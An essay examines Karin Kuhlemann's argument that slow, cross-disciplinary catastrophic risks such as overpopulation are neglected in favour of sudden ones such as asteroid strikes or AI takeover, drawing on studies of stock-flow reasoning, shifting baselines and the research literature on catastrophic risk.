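# Karin Kuhlemann on why slow catastrophic risks are neglected: complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit

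## Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and political theorist, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks, such as an asteroid strike or a takeover by hostile artificial intelligence, are sudden, easy to classify and tied to ideas about technology. Unsexy risks build up slowly from ordinary behaviour and belong to no single academic discipline. Climate change is one, and human overpopulation is her leading example. In her recorded talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (Kuhlemann, 2019), she argues that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or relabel them as something else. She thinks this difference is not necessarily rational, and that unsexy risks may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones. The title of the written version, *Complexity,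 creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019), lists her three explanations for the neglect.

### Origin of the paper

When the paper came out, Kuhlemann was practising public, financial services and regulatory law and studying for a doctorate in political theory at University College London, according to Physical Attraction (2019), a podcast on which she discussed population. Her HuffPost contributor profile, *Karin Kuhlemann*, also lists degrees in law, politics and biology, and a past trusteeship of Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns on population size. She therefore came to the subject as an advocate, but she had some familiarity with sudden catastrophes too, because she also sat on the advisory board of ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after a global disaster.

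Kuhlemann developed her argument during a research programme on existential risk held in Gothenburg, Sweden, in September and October 2017. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, recalls daily seminars that went on for hours. Anders Sandberg, who organised the programme with Häggström, lists a talk by Kuhlemann at the opening workshop that already had complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit in its title. She spoke on the same theme at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2018. The journal *Foresight* published her paper online that November and in print in March 2019, in a special issue of ten papers from the Gothenburg discussions.

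Kuhlemann was writing from inside the field, and her criticism was aimed partly at the issue's other contributors. In *Guest editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) concede that many scenarios elsewhere in the issue are rapid, dramatic and a little like science fiction, and they recommend Kuhlemann's paper as "an effective antidote". According to the list in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Existential risk to humanity*, she also co-wrote another paper in the issue, with thirteen others, on the trajectories civilisation might follow over millions or billions of years.

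### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The field uses two overlapping terms. Häggström and Rhodes adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term covers more than extinction, and the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) includes collapse without recovery and certain dystopias. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of very large loss of life or wellbeing across the world, whether or not humanity survives. Some researchers use the death of a tenth of the world's population as a rough marker. A plague that killed two billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

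In the abstract of her paper, Kuhlemann questions whether existential risks "really are dramatically more pressing" than other global catastrophic risks. This matters to her argument because she also proposes that many of the risks commonly regarded as existential are sexy ones. If extinction is incomparably worse than anything short of it, then a preference for studying those risks could be sensible triage, and there would be much less neglect to explain.

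The argument that extinction is incomparably worse goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the gap between the two wars was larger, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent everything that would have come after. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites Bostrom's estimate, which he considers conservative, that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, or ten billion, which is more than the present population of the world. Decision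 theorists call this product of value and probability expected value.

Urgency alone does not refute this arithmetic. On Bostrom's figure, saving a billion people from certain death is worth the same as lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten million. Anyone who shares Kuhlemann's doubt therefore has to reject a premise of the argument. One premise is that adding happy people to the world is good in itself, which many philosophers deny. Others are that the future will be long and mostly good, and that somebody knows how to shift the probability of extinction by even a tiny amount. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost future value at all, because they think this builds in utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold.

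Another reply accepts the long view but holds that catastrophes short of extinction can also affect the long run. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report based on population dynamics, concludes that preventing some non-existential catastrophes should rank alongside preventing existential ones. This reply may be more promising for Kuhlemann, since slow damage could also permanently curtail humanity's potential, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be quick.

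Most people do not share Parfit's view when asked without preparation. Schubert and colleagues put a version of the comparison to 2,507 participants, made up of British and American adults and Oxford students. They lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery seem plausible, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and total loss as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

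| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people; no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people; prompt to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people; humanity, if it survives, reaches a far better world | 77% | 67% |

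Every change raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long run, so their unprompted answers may not reflect their considered views. That seems partly right, but even after an explicit reminder about the long run, half of the British participants and three in five of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. Large majorities found it uniquely bad only when the scenario described a future without war, crime or sadness. Among 71 people whose chief cause was reducing existential risk, 86% of those who answered the unprompted version found extinction uniquely bad, so the specialists Kuhlemann was addressing start with a different view from the public's.

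These findings also complicate her complaint, because sexy risks may get more attention than unsexy ones but still get little. Schubert and colleagues wanted to explain why the world spends so little on preventing extinction, including extinction from hostile AI. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) had 251 Americans rank eight social issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, although the median participant put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%.

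### The typology

In an introduction to risk research for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Nathaniel Cooke summarises Kuhlemann's typology as three contrasts.

One difference Kuhlemann draws between sexy and unsexy risks is how neatly they fit into existing fields of knowledge. An asteroid strike belongs to astronomy; a pandemic to epidemiology, pathology and medicine; and a hostile AI takeover to computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Unsexy risks cut across disciplines, and no existing institution deals with "this sort of thing". Researchers find them hard to study, explain and fund.

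The two groups also differ in speed. Sexy risks reach a crisis within hours, or a few years at most, while unsexy risks build up gradually, often as hidden damage to shared goods. People adjust their idea of what is normal as these risks grow.

The remaining contrast is between technology and behaviour. In sexy risks, some advanced technology is the cause of the problem, its only solution, or both. Cooke notes that either role flatters human abilities. Human conduct and attitudes drive the unsexy risks, and preventing or even softening them may take radical social change.

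Real cases fit Kuhlemann's three contrasts unevenly, so the contrasts work better as scales than as a way to sort risks into two groups. No technology causes an asteroid strike, so asteroids count as a technological risk only through the rockets that might deflect them. Climate change is slow and cuts across disciplines, but power stations and engines produce much of it, and many of the proposed remedies are technical. Hostile AI looks sudden only on some accounts. Häggström and Rhodes report that Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, in the same issue of *Foresight*, argued against the likelihood of a very rapid machine takeover.

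Cooke has a reservation about the word "risk". Disaster scholars use it for possible bad outcomes, which depend on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard, and he suggests that Kuhlemann is really sorting "threats". He imagines a case in which climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation push a group of eco-terrorists to release engineered pathogens, and humanity dies out largely because badly run governments respond too late. A typology that sorts whole risks has trouble with this case because the ending is sexy but most of the causes are unsexy, and Cooke doubts that it makes sense to call it extinction from synthetic biology.

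### From the contrasts to the causes

Each contrast can be paired with a term from Kuhlemann's title, though this is an interpretation of the typology. Messy risks are neglected because of their complexity, and gradual ones because of creeping normalcy, Jared Diamond's term for change so slow that people accept each new state as normal. Conceit leads people to neglect risks rooted in behaviour, because those who trust human ingenuity to solve any problem see little reason to change how they live. This last pairing is the loosest, since conceit could just as easily make people complacent about an asteroid.

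Kuhlemann's own wording varies. In the abstract, she attributes the neglect of overpopulation to complexity, cognitive biases and a "hubris-laden failure of imagination". Hubris is close to conceit, but cognitive biases are a much broader category than creeping normalcy. In the summary of her talk, complexity and "creep" are features of the problems, and they do harm through the biases and behavioural weaknesses of the people who face them. That version is arguably the clearest of the three, because it separates the features of a hazard from those of its observers.

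The biases come from heuristics and biases, a branch of psychology that uses experiments to study mental shortcuts and the regular errors they produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) was an early attempt to apply this research to catastrophes. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so residents of flood plains prepare for floods like the ones they remember but not for larger ones. People also respond weakly to scale. When researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People are overconfident as well. In one experiment, participants gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer lay outside the range 42.6% of the time.

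None of these errors singles out unsexy risks. Yudkowsky's concern was the neglect of human extinction, which nobody can remember because it has never happened. His material on vivid detail does support Kuhlemann's distinction, however. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than a separate group gave to the break alone, although adding an event can only make a scenario less likely. Yudkowsky also complained that discussions of existential risk often take their categories from films and novels, which favors risks with a plot over risks that consist of a trend.

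He closed with a warning against using psychology in place of argument: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" By this standard, Kuhlemann's account of why people ignore overpopulation matters only if overpopulation really is a catastrophe in the making. According to Cooke, the vast majority of scholars of global catastrophic risk do not take that claim seriously.

### Overpopulation as a "pattern of risking"

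Kuhlemann uses "overpopulation" to mean a population larger than its resources can sustain at the level of consumption one can realistically expect. In the abstract, she calls it the most unsexy and pervasive of all global catastrophic risks, and tentatively suggests thinking of it as a "pattern of risking".

The phrase treats risk as something people do. Kuhlemann's HuffPost profile also uses the word, saying that her doctoral work on the right to have children included the "normative implications" of risking, or what it implies about how people ought to act. Her dissertation, *The right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies*, suggests a likely meaning. She argues that a parent who has a child creates duties for other people without their agreement, along with a lifetime of needs that limited common resources must meet. A pattern of risking would then be a very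 large number of such acts, each of which passes a small risk on to others. The catastrophe would come from their combined effect rather than from any single birth. She concludes that respect for fundamental rights requires suitable policies to lower birth rates.

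## Complexity: risks that are hard to model and belong to no one field

Complexity could lead to neglect in two ways. People may misjudge how a harm builds up and so see no urgency. Or they may understand it well enough, but no discipline, ministry or funder considers it part of its job. Experiments can test the first explanation, while testing the second requires looking at what researchers study.

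### Misjudging a slow drain

In *Any size population will do?*, Kuhlemann (2018) compares natural resources to a bank account that is someone's only livelihood. Somebody else made a large deposit, and the holder doesn't know its exact size. If withdrawals exceed the interest, the money will eventually run out, but the holder may see little sign of trouble for years and conclude that the money will last forever.

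Kuhlemann gives no figures, but a simple example illustrates the trap. Suppose the deposit is 1,000, the account earns 3% a year, and the holder withdraws 50 at the end of each year. The balance after one year is 1,000 + 30 − 50 = 980, a 2% loss that is easy to ignore. But a smaller balance earns less interest, so the loss grows each year. For interest alone to cover the withdrawals, the balance would have to be 50 ÷ 0.03 = 1,666.67. It starts 666.67 short, and the shortfall grows by 3% a year, so the balance after *n* years is 1,666.67 − 666.67 × 1.03ⁿ. It falls to half the original deposit after about 19 years and runs out about 12 years later.

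| Years elapsed | Balance | Next year's interest | Cut in withdrawals needed to stop the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 40% |
| 10 | 771 | 23 | 54% |
| 19 | 498 | 15 | 70% |
| 25 | 271 | 8 | 84% |

A holder who waits until half the money is gone therefore has to cut withdrawals by 70% instead of 40%. Mistakes about the account make this worse. If the deposit was really 900, or if the interest rate was 2% from the start, the money would run out about five years sooner.

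The withdrawals in this example never grow, but the account still empties. Kuhlemann's main point about population is the same. She objects to treating a "stable" population as the goal, because it may already be too large for its resources. She also objects to taking comfort from a falling growth rate. By her figures, the world had added about 80 million people a year since the late 1970s. That is 2% of 4 billion but only 1% of 8 billion, so the rate can halve while the yearly addition stays the same.

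Researchers who study such systems call the balance a "stock" and the deposits and withdrawals "flows". Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could reason about the stock of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Emissions were then about twice the rate of natural removal, so concentrations would keep rising until emissions fell to match removal. Most students thought concentrations could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to believing that a bathtub will never overflow even though it fills faster than it drains.

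The students might have known too little about the climate, so Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, asked about a department store instead. They showed 173 graduate students on an MIT course a graph of how many people entered and left the store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most people left (95%), but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

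The graph shows when the store is fullest and when it is emptiest without any calculation. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, when the two lines cross. After that it loses more people than it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end. About three in ten students chose the minute when the store was filling fastest as the fullest, and about as many chose the minute when it was emptying fastest as the emptiest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a total to rise and fall along with the flow that feeds it. Anyone who reasons this way about population will think the problem is shrinking when growth slows, even though the population is still growing.

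Cronin and colleagues then tested simpler explanations. A simpler line graph with 12 minutes of data brought no statistically significant improvement, and people did no better with a table or written text than with graphs. With bar charts, 69% found the minute with the most shoppers in the store, compared with 52% with line graphs, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Among 47 undergraduates, changing the problem to water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars made no clear difference, although with only 13 to 18 people per version, the experiment could have detected only large effects. Another group could leave early if they got everything right, but only 16% and 13% solved the two stock questions on the first attempt, and some were still stuck after an hour. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same failure in a separate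 experiment with 400 participants.

Other researchers think the format of the questions produces much of the error. Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, gave 148 Americans the usual questions and a version about the overall pattern, which asked whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each half of the period. In the usual format, 20% answered the first stock question correctly and 16% the second. In the new format, 57% and 77% did. The new questions were easier, and a guesser had a one-in-three chance of being right. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about a third of the participants knew the first answer and two thirds the second, which is still a large improvement. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, a study of 277 people aged 18 to 75, also attributes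 the error to format, as its title indicates. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, tested 214 people on an open online course and found that apparently similar questions about carbon dioxide gave seemingly contradictory results.

Many people can evidently see that a total is rising when asked directly. They do worse when they have to work out for themselves how the flows add up, which is arguably closer to what a newspaper reader has to do with a graph of emissions or birth rates.

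The experiments support Kuhlemann's conclusion more than they support complexity as the explanation. Earlier researchers had blamed poor performance on delays, feedback and the number of variables. The department store task has none of these, and people still failed it, so a slow drain can be hard to judge even when it is simple. Unlike the general biases Yudkowsky collected, this error mainly affects how people judge unsexy risks, because a risk such as an asteroid strike involves no balance of inflows and outflows to misread. Its connection with neglect is less certain. Sterman and Booth Sweeney were trying to explain why most Americans thought climate change was a serious risk but also thought large cuts in emissions could wait. Misunderstanding stocks might explain that delay, but it can't explain why people fail to think about a risk at all.

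### Systemic risk and divided institutions

Environmental problems have complications that the department store lacks. *Navigating systemic risks* (Schweizer and Juhola, 2024) defines a systemic risk as the possible breakdown of a whole system that society depends on, such as health care or the energy supply, rather than of a single part.

Such systems contain feedback, in which an effect alters its own cause. For example, warming may reduce the capacity to produce green energy, which would slow the emissions cuts meant to limit warming. They also have thresholds, or tipping points, at which a system that has changed little under growing stress shifts abruptly. Failures also cascade from one system to the next, as when the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami of 2011 led to the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. The bank account is a milder example because it declines smoothly and its holder can check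 the balance, whereas a fishery might collapse without such warning.

All this makes systemic risks hard to study. Researchers have to decide where a system ends before they can model it, and Schweizer and Juhola point out that researchers' models come from particular disciplines. Data from before a tipping point are little help in predicting what happens after it, and experts may disagree even about which kind of model to use. The results are also awkward to communicate, because the same evidence can have several legitimate interpretations, which can support different policies.

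Governments have mostly managed risk by dividing it up. Schweizer and Juhola count occupational safety, transport and food safety among the successes of this approach. It works less well for a problem like climate change, which begins largely in energy systems and can affect food, migration and armed conflict. An agency or funder with a narrow remit can reasonably regard most of that as someone else's responsibility.

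In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint about research on existential risk. They think the field searches for single hazards that could kill everyone, when catastrophes come from hazards acting on vulnerable societies that respond badly. A moderate volcanic eruption, for instance, could be catastrophic if it hit critical infrastructure. In their view, speculative hazards get priority because "a seemingly more complete story can be told" about them. Evidence limits what anyone can plausibly claim about climate change, but there is far less evidence to limit scenarios about hostile AI.

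Many sexy risks are also systemic, which is a difficulty for Kuhlemann. Schweizer and Juhola's two main cases of systemic risk are climate change and COVID-19. In Kuhlemann's typology a pandemic is quick and has recognised disciplines to study it, yet COVID-19 disrupted food supply, finance, education and much else, and hardly anyone would have called it neglected at the time. Crossing institutional boundaries does not seem to be enough to make a risk neglected. Speed probably matters more, since a pandemic causes deaths within weeks.

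### What catastrophic-risk researchers study

If sexy risks get most of the attention, they should dominate what researchers publish. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a large catalogue of academic work for the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents and grouped those that shared many references. Annual output grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change a close second.

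AI's lead fits Kuhlemann's claim, and so does the shortage of work on ecosystem collapse, which Jehn and colleagues find surprising given its likely scale. The position of climate change does not fit. Neither does the absence of research on asteroids and comets, which should be among the sexiest risks, or the lack of a separate group for nuclear war. Overpopulation has no group either. Jehn and colleagues mention it when they cite Kuhlemann as tracing many global catastrophes to that single cause.

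Their explanation for these gaps is mainly historical. Scientists had been working on nuclear war and ecological breakdown long before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, so they had little need for a new label. Asteroids may be missing because a large impact is unlikely any time soon. AI was a newer worry, and much of the early work on existential risk dealt with it. On this reading, hostile AI became prominent in existential risk research partly because no older field already studied it. This is nearly the opposite of Kuhlemann's argument that risks belonging to no one field get left out.

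The count also leaves out most climate research, which never uses either search term, and much technical work on AI safety, which appears on online forums that the catalogue doesn't cover. It measures what one small field emphasises, and the wider world has other priorities. The general literature on climate change is far larger than the literature on AI takeover, and climate change has its own intergovernmental panel, whose regular assessments Jehn and colleagues recommend as a model for research on catastrophic risk. They also cite Boyd and Wilson's study of the United Nations digital library, in which nuclear war made up 69% of the mentions of existential hazards.

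Climate change can therefore be under-studied as a possible cause of global catastrophe without being neglected in general. Something similar may be true of population. Many people study population numbers, and Kuhlemann relies on detailed United Nations projections, but she finds a lack of work that treats population as a catastrophic risk.

### The finite pool of worry

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that attention to sexy risks comes at the expense of unsexy ones, which would make Kuhlemann's contrast matter more. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers treat them as having exceptional powers. Conservationists see a similar effect with animals, since the public cares far more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat.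 Agar and Vilaça think that Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, gives artificial superintelligence the same advantage over climate change.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report. An extrinsic cause, such as a gripping film, changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but suspect that part of the increase came from Hollywood. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry. If the pool is fixed, more worry about an AI like Skynet leaves less for the climate.

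Agar and Vilaça do not estimate how much worry AI deserves, so they cannot say how much of the present amount is excess. Progress in AI since they wrote has also given people more intrinsic reasons for concern. Their argument that worry about AI reduces worry about the climate is weaker still. The passage they quote from Elke Weber is about attention, which she calls "small and very finite", and attention is not quite the same as worry. Someone who spends an evening reading about AI cannot spend it reading about the climate, but may worry about both. Agar and Vilaça also allow that humanity's collective pool of worry might grow, and that people can divide the worrying among themselves.

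The spread of COVID-19 in 2020 created something close to a natural experiment in the figures that Jehn and colleagues collected. The number of new documents on pandemics rose that year, while the number in every other group of catastrophic risk research fell or stayed level. The field's total output dipped, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers moved over to pandemics, which would be a clear case of one risk drawing effort from others. However, the effort in this case was researchers' working time, and they were responding to a real emergency rather than to a charismatic story.

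In the same figures, however, each topic's share of research has stayed fairly similar since 2010, even as the field grew roughly fifteenfold. Research on AI expanded without visibly pushing out research on climate change, perhaps because interest in one catastrophe brought people and money into the study of catastrophes generally. Fears of an AI takeover don't seem to have drawn public concern away from other risks either, given the low priority that Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave to preventing extinction.

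### Whether AI risk is neat

Kuhlemann's typology also assumes that hostile AI is easy to classify. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature whose contributors don't agree on what AI is. Some define it by competition with humans, in the tradition of Alan Turing's imitation game and later contests between people and machines. Others define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, which are much harder to observe. Few papers consider the infrastructure, companies and politics that any powerful AI would depend on.

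Bareis and colleagues are critics of this literature, and their method may make it look more disordered than it is. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and excluded work that was not peer reviewed, which leaves out much of the technical research. But disagreement over what the hazard is would be surprising if AI risk fitted neatly into computer science. Jehn and colleagues also found AI in essentially all their groups of research, including those on pandemics and risk management.

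AI risk gets a great deal of attention even though it is about as complex as the risks Kuhlemann calls unsexy. Cremer and Kemp's remark about complete stories may explain this better than the number of disciplines involved. People can easily picture a machine that turns on its makers, whatever the experts disagree about, but the slow loss of soil or fish has no comparable story.

Jehn and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Kasirzadeh asks for more work on "accumulative" AI risk, where threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up gradually until they bring about an irreversible collapse. This would be one of Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks, even though a hostile AI takeover may be a "sexy" one.

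## Creeping normalcy: gradual change that becomes the standard of comparison

People have time to get used to slow damage, whereas a pandemic alarms them within weeks. In a 1995 essay, the biologist Daniel Pauly described how this can happen even to experts, and called it "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there. Stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, so its standard is lower. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old anecdotes about catches seriously because they preserve some evidence of how abundant fish once were.

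The geographer Jared Diamond popularised the phrase "creeping normalcy" in *Collapse* (2005), his book on why past societies failed. In his talk *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, he credits the phrase to politicians, who use it for slow trends hidden inside large fluctuations. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so people's idea of normal gradually worsens too, and decades may pass before someone realises how much better things used to be. This shift can happen within a single lifetime, whereas the baseline Pauly describes moves when one generation replaces another. Kuhlemann applies creeping normalcy to damage to shared goods and, by Cooke's account, thinks the adjustment is often subconscious.

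Diamond lists creeping normalcy among the reasons why a society fails to perceive a problem that has already arrived. Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), a teaching outline of the matching chapter in *Collapse*, puts slow trends hidden by "noise" in the same category. Diamond treats failing to tackle a perceived problem as a separate step, and thinks it may be the most common failure. He often traces it to conflicts of interest. Until 1971, for example, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers because no state law required them to clean it up.

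Kuhlemann uses creeping normalcy to explain more than Diamond does. She also uses it to help explain why people play down or relabel unsexy risks, which they can hardly do unless they have noticed them.

### How a slow loss escapes notice

In *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes* (HuffPost UK), Kuhlemann writes that soil erosion reduces crop yields by 0.3% a year, a figure she credits to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. If nothing else affected harvests, each would be 99.7% of the last. A farmer who compared each harvest with the average of the previous five would always see a shortfall of about 0.9%, because the average would fall along with the harvests. Meanwhile, the loss since the start would grow to 3% after 10 years, 6% after 20 and 9% after 32. Kuhlemann gives 10% by 2050, apparently by adding up the yearly losses and rounding.

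Weather can hide even the 0.9%. Suppose good and bad seasons scatter the harvests around the falling trend with a standard deviation of 5% of the starting yield, so that about two thirds of them land within that distance of the trend. The 5% is only an illustration. The table shows what the farmer would find in year 32, depending on the standard of comparison.

| Standard of comparison | Underlying shortfall | Chance that the harvest falls below the standard |
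|---|---|---|
| The previous year's harvest | 0.3% | 52% |
| The average of the previous five harvests | 0.9% | 56% |
| The normal yield 32 years earlier | 9.2% | 97% |

A farmer who compares each harvest with the one from a year or five years earlier sees good years nearly as often as bad ones and has no particular reason for alarm, but knowing the original yield would show him that almost every harvest falls short of it.

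Kuhlemann expects global warming to reduce productivity by another 10% by 2050, while the population grows by two billion. The population was 7.5 billion when she wrote, so with that growth, a 20% fall in output would leave about 37% less food per person, if nothing else changed.

Kuhlemann notes, however, that fertilisers, irrigation, pesticides and high-yield crops have greatly increased how much food people can grow. Where yields are rising, erosion makes the gain smaller instead of causing a visible decline. That makes the damage harder to see, but it also makes soil a weaker example of creeping normalcy, because even a farmer with a perfect memory would remember smaller harvests and would not know how much undamaged soil could have produced. Diamond treats this kind of ignorance separately from creeping normalcy. The first settlers of Australia and the Pacific island of Mangareva could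 not tell that the soil was poor, because most of the nutrients were in the lush vegetation growing on it.

### Forgetting, perceiving and accepting

People can fail to respond to a gradual change because they do not notice it, because they have forgotten or never knew what came before, or because they notice it and accept it. Writers on shifting baselines often treat these explanations as one, but the evidence for each is different.

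Sarah Papworth and three colleagues studied forgetting in a survey that Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes as the first evidence of shifting baselines. They asked 50 residents of Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire, to name its three most common birds in 2006 and 20 years earlier. Older people were more accurate than younger people about the earlier period, though both did equally well for 2006. Residents also said whether four familiar species had become more or less common, and accuracy rose with age for house sparrows, starlings and wood pigeons.

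Older people unsurprisingly know more about the past. A more telling result is that people who thought nothing had changed tended to fill gaps in their memory with birds that are common now. The researchers call this "personal amnesia", as distinct from the "generational amnesia" of young people whose elders have not passed on their knowledge.

The test was small, though, and the two correct lists of common birds differed by only one species, with blackbirds replacing feral pigeons. Younger residents were also worse at recognising that wood pigeons had increased, so a shifting baseline can hide improvements as well as losses. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), including Papworth, offer further evidence in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* but say there is still little of it.

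Graphs allow a cleaner test of perception because people can see the whole record at once, without relying on memory. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments with 799 people. The first introduced participants to Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while the other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data.

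People who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Records from five real lakes produced a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7. Across the experiments, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake record thought the pattern changed at a definite point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues call these perceived sudden shifts an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

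This is probably the closest thing to an experimental test of Kuhlemann's claim about speed. The trend was equally strong in both conditions, but people thought it mattered more when it looked sudden. Suddenness may not be the only reason, since a frozen lake is easier to picture than an average temperature, and people can't skate on a lake that no longer freezes. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research group's own account of the project, acknowledges that emotion and reduced mental effort could also play a part. It also leaves open whether such graphs lead anyone to act. The people who saw the smooth temperature record were not indifferent, as their average rating was still 6.6.

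Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, come nearest to measuring acceptance. They compared local weather with 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. Because some counties had warmed more than others since the 1980s, and some had cooled at certain times of year, the researchers could estimate how people's responses to the same temperature varied with their county's recent temperatures.

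People posted more about the weather when a cold season was unusually cold, or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot, but this effect soon faded if the unusual temperatures persisted. Where cold seasons had been 3°C colder than in 1981–1990 for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. They judged the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. The effect of heat faded even faster, though those estimates were less precise.

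Moore and colleagues then applied this moving standard to projections for the rest of the century under very high emissions. The warming was very large relative to 1981–2010, but it stayed only slightly above zero relative to what people would have become used to. On average, 26% of years were cooler than expected.

People might have commented less because they had adapted and the weather no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures were still associated with more negative posts after five to ten years of exposure, so the researchers concluded that people had normalised the conditions without adapting to them. That is a reasonable reading, but people may not know that the weather is worsening their mood, and they may stop posting about heat because they have already mentioned it. The data also can't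 show whether anyone had forgotten the older climate.

Moore and colleagues call their finding a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will leap out of boiling water but stay in slowly heated water until it dies. They acknowledge that the story is apocryphal. A frog dropped into boiling water would die instead of leaping out. Some nineteenth-century experimenters reported that frogs stayed put when the heating was slow enough, but modern biologists point out that frogs control their temperature by moving, so a slowly heated frog will jump out.

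### Recognition, records and adaptation

Climate change is a counterexample to the idea that slow harms go unseen, because governments, scientists and most of the public know about it. Yet Diamond uses it as his main modern case of creeping normalcy. His account better fits the early decades of warming, when large swings from year to year made the trend hard to detect. It does not explain why many of the Americans whom Sterman and Booth Sweeney discuss preferred to wait even though they accepted that the problem was serious. Moore and colleagues suggest a more limited effect, in which brief public attention gives politicians fewer opportunities to act.

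Population growth is an even harder case for the theory, because censuses record it and people don't need to remember 1960 to know that it has happened. Kuhlemann would need to show that people have become used to the effects of growth, such as depleted fisheries and lost wildlife, and do not connect them with population. The studies of birds, lakes and weather do not test whether people make that connection.

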